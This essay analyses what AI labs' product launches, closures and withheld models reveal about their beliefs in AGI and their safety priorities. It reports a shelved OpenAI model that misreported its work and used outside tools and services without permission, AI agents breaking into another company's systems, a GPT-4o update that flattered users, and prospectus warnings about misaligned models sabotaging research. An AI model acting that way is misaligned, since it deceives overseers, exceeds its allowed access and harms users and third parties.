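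The difference matters because Newport wrote that Altman was "betting his company" on ads beside AI videos and on AI pornography. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At the lower figure of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, Sora's losses would have been less than 1% of that. At the higher figure, they would have been about 12%, which would make Sora a large experiment but not a bet of the whole company.

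### One closure, two explanations

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after launching the app and a day after promoting it. The app and website would shut on 26 April, and developers would lose access on 24 September. The closure ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In Axios's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, a source said that no money had changed hands.

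OpenAI explained its decision to shut down Sora partly in terms of AGI. It told Information Age that it would focus its computing on AI agents and its goal of building AGI, and that pursuing this goal meant choosing "the highest-value uses" of its chips. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman as saying that he loved Sora but that OpenAI had to put its computing into "automated researchers and companies".

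Brockman gave Kantrowitz a more technical version, saying that the Sora models were on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to pursue both. He thought OpenAI had settled how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". The Sora researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, but for robotics.

Commercial reasons explain the closure equally well. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* linked the closure to a possible share offering, since OpenAI would want to drop products that lost money and attracted lawsuits before going public. *AI plot twist* (Oreskovic, 2026) also mentioned the planned offering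 and the legal risks, along with fierce competition from Anthropic and Google.

The Journal's reporting supports the commercial account in more detail. Tangermann writes in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* that, according to the newspaper, OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products, and neither Sora's bills nor its copyright problems had been decisive. The Decoder, summarising the same report, emphasised pressure from Anthropic most and added that OpenAI had cancelled training runs for new video models.

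OpenAI moved the chips from Sora to a new model code-named Spud. Brockman described Spud as a new base for all of OpenAI's later models, containing perhaps two years of research. It would also power the coding and business products. The move therefore served both research and sales, so the two accounts of Sora's closure could both be true.

Some details of OpenAI's choices are weak evidence for one account over the other. OpenAI kept image generation, a consumer feature that people often use for fun. Brockman said it could do so because the image generator was built on the GPT technology and didn't need a separate branch. But he also called it very popular, which is a commercial reason to keep it. Moving Sora's researchers to robotics is slightly better evidence of long-term aims, since robots were unlikely to make money before a share offering. The move may also have been meant to keep good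 researchers from leaving.

An observer who counted the launch of Sora as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost belief in near-term AGI should count its closure as a sign that they believed in it. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose leaders who expect AGI soon would launch such an app with 50% probability and leaders who doubt it with 70%. An observer who began at even odds would be 42% confident after the launch that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI soon. If the believers would then close the app with 60% probability and the doubters with 45%, the observer's confidence would rise to 49%.

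Newport wrote that whether Sora lasted was "somewhat beside the point", because what mattered was that OpenAI had launched it. That is fair if the claim is only about October 2025. But Parekh, in *AI: OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics*, reports that OpenAI has also "indefinitely" shelved its plans for erotic chatbots, another of Newport's three signs. OpenAI has rapidly expanded the third, advertising.

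The best evidence for Newport's view may be Brockman's admission, in a December video quoted by Inc., that OpenAI had taken computing power away from its research teams so that ChatGPT users could generate pictures. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". The company knowingly slowed its research to please consumers, but calling that a sacrifice suggests that he expected the research to matter.

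### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI (The Business Index, *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It showed them to people on the free and Go plans, who make up the great majority of users (杨, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, 2026). OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let advertisers see private conversations. Anthropic mocked the plan in its first Super Bowl campaign.

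The ads were more conventional than the paid referrals that Doug and colleagues had forecast when GPT-5 came out. In March 2026, OpenAI also shifted its shopping features from handling purchases towards helping people browse products.

The business grew quickly anyway. On 31 August, less than 200 days after the launch, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, found that OpenAI had gone from accepting advertisers in one country in April to listing 63 by late September. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah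 Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may not hold, since retailers spend unusually heavily on ads around Cyber Monday.

OpenAI's total revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Journal's figures in Forlini's article. Advertising therefore made up about 4% of revenue at its earlier pace and 6% at its holiday pace. Advertising has grown while the total run rate has hardly moved for two months, so it may soon matter more.

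OpenAI says that ads help it keep a free version of ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. This is believable if they use a cheap model, but ads could not cover much use of the best one. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year would come to about $2 for each weekly user. At September's list price for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, $2 would pay for about 5,700 requests with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written, or around 110 a week. At the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, it would pay for about 70 such requests a year.

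Altman's "last resort" remark suggests that something changed between 2024 and 2026. Perhaps OpenAI needed money more than he had expected, or he came to dislike ads less. Either could have happened while he still believed AGI was close.

A more careful version of Newport's argument would look at how long a product takes to pay off. If a company began a project that couldn't earn back its cost for fifteen years, and that AGI would make worthless, we could reasonably infer that its leaders didn't expect AGI within five years. ChatGPT's ads are nearly the opposite case, because OpenAI already had the audience and the ads were selling at a rate of $1 billion a year within seven months. Even someone sure that AGI would arrive in 2028 might think the ads worthwhile.

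### Teaching models one task at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a related argument based on how labs train their models. His argument is the stronger of the two, because a training method depends more directly on what a lab thinks its models can and can't do.

AI companies increasingly train models by trial and error in practice environments. These are simulated tasks, such as finding something on a website or building a financial model in Excel, in which a program can check whether the AI succeeded. A supply chain of firms now builds these environments. According to the researcher Beren Millidge, whom Dwarkesh quotes, labs also spend billions of dollars having doctors and other experts write questions and example answers.

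Dwarkesh thinks this spending poses a dilemma for anyone who expects AGI within a few years. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, labs have no reason to teach them Excel in advance, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use, and an AI that did would lack what makes human workers valuable. He describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that an AI lab could easily train a model to do that. Dwarkesh replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Every job includes hundreds of tasks like this, and they change from day to day.

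#### The replies that Dwarkesh considers

People who expect AGI soon have told Dwarkesh that clumsy, task-by-task training is a way to build an AI that can do AI research. Millions of copies of that AI could then work out how to make models learn from experience.

He finds this "super implausible". People have been trying to solve the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that an AI without a child's ability to learn would succeed. An AI researcher also doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. If the labs believed in this plan, they wouldn't spend money teaching models to make such slides, so this spending suggests that they expect models to remain bad at learning on the job.

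The second reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. Dwarkesh accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks it fails for most work because so much of what an employee knows applies only to one company.

That concession weakens the argument more than he allows. His evidence that labs doubt AGI is that they train models to use browsers and Excel, which are among the most widely shared tools in office work. A lab that expected its models to learn on the job would still have reason to teach them these tools in advance. Labs paying for training in the habits of individual companies would be stronger evidence, but he thinks such training is rarely worth the cost.

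The dilemma also leaves out uncertainty. Suppose a set of spreadsheet exercises costs a lab $10 million and will bring in $50 million over the next year, unless models first learn to pick up such skills by themselves, which would make the exercises worthless. Buying them makes sense if the lab thinks there is more than a 20% chance that models won't learn to do this in time. A lab that was 75% sure of having self-taught models within weeks should therefore still buy the exercises. The purchase would show that the lab wasn't certain, but not that it thought AGI was far off.

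The PowerPoint objection has a similar weakness. An AI researcher doesn't need to make slides, but customers will pay for them, and the lab can spend that money on computing for its research.

#### How 2026 bears on the argument

In the April 2026 interview, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company was "70-80%" of the way to AGI. He also said that since about mid-2025 it had been building environments to show its models what real programming is like, with messy code and interruptions. Dwarkesh considers these two things hard to reconcile. Brockman didn't seem to see a tension, though he had reasons to sound confident.

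This may be because they mean different things by AGI. Dwarkesh means a system that learns like a person and could completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge work. Brockman expected a system that would still be uneven but could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. A lab could conceivably reach Brockman's version by covering one kind of computer task after another, in which case training in browsers and spreadsheets would be a step toward AGI. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work a system can do and doesn't require it to learn in any particular way.

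Some evidence suggests that the skills spread further than Dwarkesh expected. Brockman said that people at OpenAI had begun to use Codex, which it had built for programmers, for ordinary office work, and Kantrowitz had heard of someone using it to edit video. In late 2025, models went from handling perhaps 20% of a programmer's tasks to 80%, and Brockman attributed much of that leap to better base models. If he is right, general improvement contributed at least as much as task-by-task training. These are a few anecdotes from a company describing its own product, and none shows a model learning a job over months, as a new employee does.

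The reply about automating AI research also looks more plausible now that Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. But Dwarkesh doubted whether such an AI could discover how to learn from experience, and helping with a lot of research doesn't settle that.

### What OpenAI's leaders could have known

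The view that progress had stalled by late 2025 now looks plainly wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science about which problems are hard. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Computers have checked both proofs step by step.

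Dwarkesh had never said that progress was stalling. In December 2025 he wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. A year with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and two flat months of revenue at OpenAI fits that description fairly well. But OpenAI has lost business to rivals, so its revenue is a poor measure of how useful AI has become.

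Newport's claim, however, was about what OpenAI's leaders believed in October 2025, and they could have been pessimistic and wrong. The 2026 results are only indirect evidence of their beliefs. Leaders see unreleased work, so they were more likely to be confident if it was going well. By Brockman's account, some of the research behind Spud must have been well under way when Sora came out. But promising research can still disappoint, as GPT-4.5 had disappointed some of OpenAI's staff.

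What OpenAI's leaders did and said that autumn is more relevant. Altman wrote on his blog that "if AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will", it might find out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing. The company's infrastructure contracts were a more serious commitment than a blog post. By the time of the Stratechery interview, the Financial Times had valued its recent deals at about a trillion dollars, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's own revenue to pay for them. Leaders who thought AI had stopped improving would have been reckless to make those commitments, unless they expected demand for their existing models to soar.

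## What does withholding a finished model show?

A lab that finishes a model and doesn't sell it gives up revenue, so observers tend to see withholding as better evidence of principle than any product launch. Withholding would be a costly signal if a company that cared only about profit would have sold the model. Anthropic limited access to a finished model in April 2026, and OpenAI shelved one in September.

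### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Amazon Web Services and six other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them repair their programs before attackers had a similar tool.

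Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. At list price, that would buy 800 billion output tokens. If Anthropic's gross margin was 80%, honouring the credits in full would cost it about $20 million.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's conversations, and if a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On the same day, it gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the block on hacking. The most recent version in the table, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also only for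 approved users.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Glasswing partners and others Anthropic chose | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5 | June | Everyone, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 | June | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Approved security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

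Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of Mythos Preview. The loss is hard to estimate because many customers who couldn't buy it will have bought one of Anthropic's other models.

#### Four explanations

Anthropic said it withheld the model because it feared misuse. If that was the main reason, one would expect it to release the model once it could block the dangerous uses, and to keep the unblocked version for people it had vetted. It did both, and it had said in April that it hoped to release models this capable to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

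A chip shortage might also have kept Mythos Preview off the market, and it clearly affected Fable 5. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, planned to charge extra after that, and said it would put the model back in those plans when it had enough capacity. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to almost nobody, since they are the same model at the same price. A company that was only short of chips also wouldn't need to choose its customers by what they did. It could have raised the price until demand fell, as OpenAI might have done with o1-pro at $600 per million tokens, and it would have had little reason to give away $100 million of usage.

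Some people suspected a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by describing a powerful model that outsiders couldn't test. If the danger was mostly marketing, independent tests should have found the model's hacking ability fairly ordinary.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5 came out, reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.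 People who had called the two models equal often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's credits paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly already used several other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

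Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that if everyone had them, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. So publicity alone is a poor explanation for withholding the model, though the company may still have welcomed the attention, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is very good advertising for its developer.

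Two of Anthropic's decisions contradict the fourth explanation, that it wanted to keep the advantage for insiders. It gave Mythos Preview to Google, a direct competitor. It also put Fable 5 on general sale when, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic said the new model beat those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark.

A milder version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview while most customers waited, and a lab loses less by selling a model once it has a better one for its own work. The Fable 5 announcement said more capable models would arrive "in the coming months".

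#### Fear of misuse as a business reason

Fear of misuse best explains the later releases, but it reveals little about Anthropic's goal, because a company that cared only about its stock market value might have waited too. If criminals had used Claude to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably new laws, all within months of a planned share sale.

The details of Fable 5 suggest that Anthropic considered both safety and sales. The company diverted most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, which annoyed scientists who would have paid for the better one. It also required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. Both rules probably lost it some customers. But the safeguard against copying the model's abilities also protects Anthropic from competitors. And Anthropic launched the model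 even though the AI Security Institute had made progress in a brief test towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards were too broad.

Outsiders can also mistake a model's absence for a company's choice. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had no access to a model of this class for 82 of the 85 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Fable 5's return. Anthropic's own decision accounted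 for 63 of those days, and the government's order for the other 19.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra that summer because of its hacking ability, holding up parts of its development and release for several weeks while it built stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The model became available to selected organisations on 3 September, and Fried reported that paying customers would get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers.

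OpenAI also paused some of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It stopped certain training runs for two weeks and held back some of the larger ones until it had set stricter safety requirements. It restarted one large run on 28 August.

A pause in training is potentially stronger evidence of a lab's priorities than a delayed launch, because the lab gives up more. Delaying a launch loses sales but lets research continue, while stopping training also delays the next model. That is a real sacrifice both for a company that wants to reach AGI first and for one that wants to sell the best model next year. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and any firm's lawyers would have advised it to stop and find out why.

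Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with the position of Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough and it didn't need to slow down. In April, Anthropic had been the one to hold a model back. A ranking of the two labs by willingness to hold back would have put Anthropic first in April and OpenAI first in August, although neither had announced a change of aims. They were dealing with different models and incidents.

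#### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, and OpenAI confirmed the decision that day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model on two measures of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

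Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its task and reporting its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer. On 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model's successor.

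The delay probably cost OpenAI much less than the price of training the model would suggest, because it had already spent that money and had plenty of other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, only the week before. The loss was therefore whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to these models' sales between some date in October and mid-November, a period of two and a half to seven weeks.

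OpenAI has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up by shelving the model, but the amount can be roughly calculated. OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $50 billion a year comes to nearly $1 billion a week. If the model would have raised revenue by 2% for five weeks, OpenAI gave up about $96 million. The loss was larger if customers left for a rival because the model was unavailable. OpenAI's revenue stayed nearly flat that autumn, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the missing model.

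#### Whether any firm would have stopped

A company that cared about safety only when it affected profits would still have had good reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wanted to put it in ChatGPT and Codex, where people give an AI a task and then leave it alone for hours. An assistant that claims to have tested a program when it hasn't is a bad product. The launch would also have come soon after the break-ins at Hugging Face and, in June, at an Australian government health portal. Another incident could have cost OpenAI far more than it would have earned from a few extra weeks of sales.

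A purely commercial firm might have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers often complain that AI agents stop too frequently to ask permission, and some might have preferred one that didn't. Many wouldn't have noticed an inaccurate report until much later. OpenAI had also already sold a model that fell short of its hopes, GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 was expensive and slightly disappointing, while GPT-6.1 Astra might have damaged customers' systems.

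As an invented example, suppose a lab that put safety first would shelve such a model 95% of the time and a lab that put profit first would do so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.4, slightly less than the 1.5 in the earlier example of a costly release. Withholding a model would be better evidence of a lab's priorities if the model's flaw hurt strangers but not customers. If a model did excellent work for everyone who paid for it but on rare occasions gave real help to someone designing a virus, a profit-first company would have less reason to hold it back. Anthropic's broad block on biology requests is closer to that case than OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

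Shelving a launch also doesn't stop a lab from using the model itself. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats internal use as a separate stage, with its own tests and monitoring. Internal use may be more valuable than release to a lab that mainly wants AI to help it build better AI.

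### Keeping the best model to make money

In July 2026, Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that labs might soon earn more by keeping their best models than by selling access to them. His argument depends on how many labs are close to the lead. If only one or two have excellent models and a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. But by July, cheap Chinese models and the efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX suggested there might be five to seven leading labs. That much competition lowers the price of access, and most of the profit then goes to whoever builds the best products on the models and owns the computers to run them.

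When several labs are level, Kantrowitz thinks they should all concentrate on products. OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead. A lab in that position might do best to keep its newest model private and use it to build software that competitors with older models couldn't match. Both companies were already moving that way, Anthropic with Claude Code and Claude Design and OpenAI with its ChatGPT "superapp".

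Competition can make it cheaper for a lab to keep its best model private. Suppose a lab would make $3 billion a year in profit by selling access to its best model, and $1 billion by selling the same customers an older one. Keeping the best model private costs it $2 billion a year, so it gains only if its own products earn more than $2 billion extra. If rivals force down the price of the best models and the $3 billion falls to $1.5 billion, keeping the model private costs only $500 million.

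But the same competition reduces what the lab can gain. If its rivals are three months behind, its private advantage lasts about three months, which leaves little time to build a product and win customers. Software companies that can't get the best model from one lab can also buy one nearly as good from another. The plan therefore works best for a lab whose lead is long enough to use privately but too short to charge customers for, which may be rare.

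Kantrowitz conceded that the plan was unlikely. It would probably wreck the labs' income from selling access to developers, a serious problem for companies about to go public. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands", he said, and he called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He had a commercial reason to say so, because developers won't build on OpenAI's models if they expect it to withdraw the best ones and compete with them. His later conduct has matched his words fairly well, since OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

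Even if no lab ever follows this argument fully, it is a reason for a profit-first company to withhold its best model. A lab that put safety first might do the same to prevent misuse, and a lab that put AGI first might do it to save chips for research. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that sells nothing, is an extreme case of withholding, yet its investors may still expect large profits.

### The models that outsiders don't see

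All these inferences start from models the public has heard of. Labs also use unreleased models internally, and outsiders usually learn about one only when the lab publishes something that model has done.

Anthropic's work on 3-SAT is a good example. In this problem, a computer must decide whether any set of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, and with 60 about a billion billion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute the hypothesis and can also count the solutions.

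Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an "internal Claude research model" found the core of the method on 16 October, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the paper appeared on 27 October. For those eleven days, Anthropic had one of the most important results in computer science, and no one could have learned this from its products.

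The model wrote 14 million tokens to find the algorithm, which would cost $700 at Fable 5's list price. The figure may leave out failed attempts, and an internal model has no list price, but it suggests that outsiders could have afforded to make the discovery first if they'd had the model. According to the paper, an internal model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time, so at least two labs had unreleased systems that could do this.

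An earlier result of this kind came in August, when an unreleased Claude found new mathematics while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reported. By Anthropic's account, the employee running the attempt contributed little more than encouragement such as "keep going". Claude had copies of itself check the proofs, look for counterexamples and search 54 papers to see whether the result was already known.

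These reports don't show how far ahead the internal models are of the ones on sale. A research model might be much more capable in general, or it might be similar to a public model but trained further in mathematics or allowed to work for longer. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, and a lab has more reason to announce a breakthrough than failed attempts.

It is also unclear when an unreleased model counts as withheld. Every lab has models it is still testing, and a few weeks of tests are part of making a product. Outsiders call a model withheld mainly when the company says so, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or when a newspaper finds out, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases the company could win credit for its caution, and Jain gave the Journal an interview. A lab that shelved a dangerous model and told nobody would win no such credit. Its decision would therefore be better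 evidence that it cared about safety for its own sake, but outsiders could not know about it.

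## Do commercial and mission incentives pull apart?

People who infer a lab's priorities from its products usually assume that profit and AGI are rival aims. This is often true over a few weeks, because a chip can't serve a customer and train the next model at the same time. But the aims may not conflict over a few years, because customers' money pays for more chips.

### How revenue buys research

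A lab using all of its 100,000 chips for research could launch a product that would occupy 10,000 of them and earn enough to rent 20,000 more. It would then have 120,000 chips, with 110,000 left for research, 10% more than before. Both an AGI-first lab and a profit-first lab would launch the product, the first to get the extra research chips and the second because the product would earn twice what its chips cost.

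The two labs would agree about other products too. If a lab can rent as many chips as it wants at the going rate, a product increases both research and profit whenever it earns more than the rent on the chips it uses. The economist Irving Fisher argued in *The Theory of Interest* (1930) that owners who can borrow and lend freely should agree on which investments to make, even if they plan to spend the returns very differently. A profitable product therefore hardly helps an observer tell the two kinds of lab apart, and the lab's use of the profit should be more informative.

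Labs can buy computing on a huge scale, even from a rival's owner. Anthropic may buy up to $120.5 billion of it through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI (Garfinkle, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue also covers more of its computing bill than it used to. Lorica calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) that each dollar the company spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

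But new chips can take a long time to arrive. Suppose the lab in the example waits 18 months for a new data center and spends the product's early revenue on building it. Research runs 10% below its old level for those 18 months and 10% above it afterwards, so the lab doesn't make up the lost work until three years after the launch. Its leaders would turn the product down if they expected AGI in two years, but would probably accept it if they expected AGI in five. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it took computing from its researchers to let ChatGPT users make pictures.

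### Where the aims part

Profit and AGI can conflict when research is slow to pay off. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $30 billion in ten years. The average return is $3 billion, but investors who want 15% a year would value that at about $740 million today, so a profit-first lab would refuse. An AGI-first lab might go ahead if the project also brought AGI closer. The conflict may be milder in AI than in most industries, because many people at the labs expect the biggest returns within a few years.

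Safety can cause a sharper conflict. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's prospectus, which states that AI has unusually large externalities (costs and benefits to people other than the buyer and seller) and that managing them partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $500 million by launching a model now instead of in three months. Launching early carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, but the lab would be bankrupt after paying $10 billion. The expected cost of the accident is therefore $100 million to the lab but $1 billion in total, so a lab that cares only about profit would launch now, while one that counts other people's losses would wait. Insurance might not close the gap between these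 two costs. Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

A lab that only wanted to build AGI as soon as possible might also launch early. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity, which means both building it and making it turn out well. A delay slows the first to help with the second. A costly delay is therefore evidence that a lab cares about avoiding harm, but it doesn't show that the lab wants AGI more than money.

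Commercial and mission incentives can also align on products that harm users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with bad ideas. By the company's own account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A flattering chatbot might keep subscribers for longer, and a lab could spend the extra revenue on research chips. An AGI-first lab therefore has the same reason to sell one as a profit-first lab, unless it cares about the users or fears a scandal.

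### Coding tools

Commercial and mission incentives align most closely in coding tools. The main example is Claude Code, which lets Claude write, run and correct programs. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) called Anthropic the clear winner in making a profit from AI models in 2026 and linked this to Claude Code's success with programmers. AI researchers also spend much of their time programming, so a better coding tool speeds up the work of the lab that makes it.

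Anthropic says in its prospectus, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. Infobae reported that the filing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 90% in September 2026. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

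Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If Claude did 26% of the work that people would otherwise have done, and they spent all the time saved on the rest, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real gain is probably smaller, because people have to check Claude's work and many experiments have to wait for chips. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would matter a great deal to a lab with either aim.

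Commercial and mission incentives agree more on building a coding tool than on selling it. A lab that wanted only faster research could keep the tool for its own staff, and selling it also helps rivals' programmers. Labs do sometimes refuse to supply a rival. *Frontier AI Labs*, an investor's essay from June 2025, mentions that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was trying to buy. Such a refusal doesn't show which aim a lab puts first, because an AGI-first lab and a profit-first lab would both rather not equip a competitor.

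#### What the prospectus says about purpose

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, the core business plan. In his summary, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic had already used the phrase in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, as the name of the last stage in a history of how the company builds its models. That stage follows today's autonomous agents and is dated "20XX?". AI agents could then become capable enough to build and train models. The essay also warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it.

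The prospectus passages in Nolan's article contain a similar warning that misaligned models inside the company could undermine its research, including safety research, or introduce weaknesses into the models it trains next. So Anthropic tells investors that the same activity is valuable and dangerous. This is consistent with Anthropic taking the danger seriously, though securities law would also push a less worried company to disclose it.

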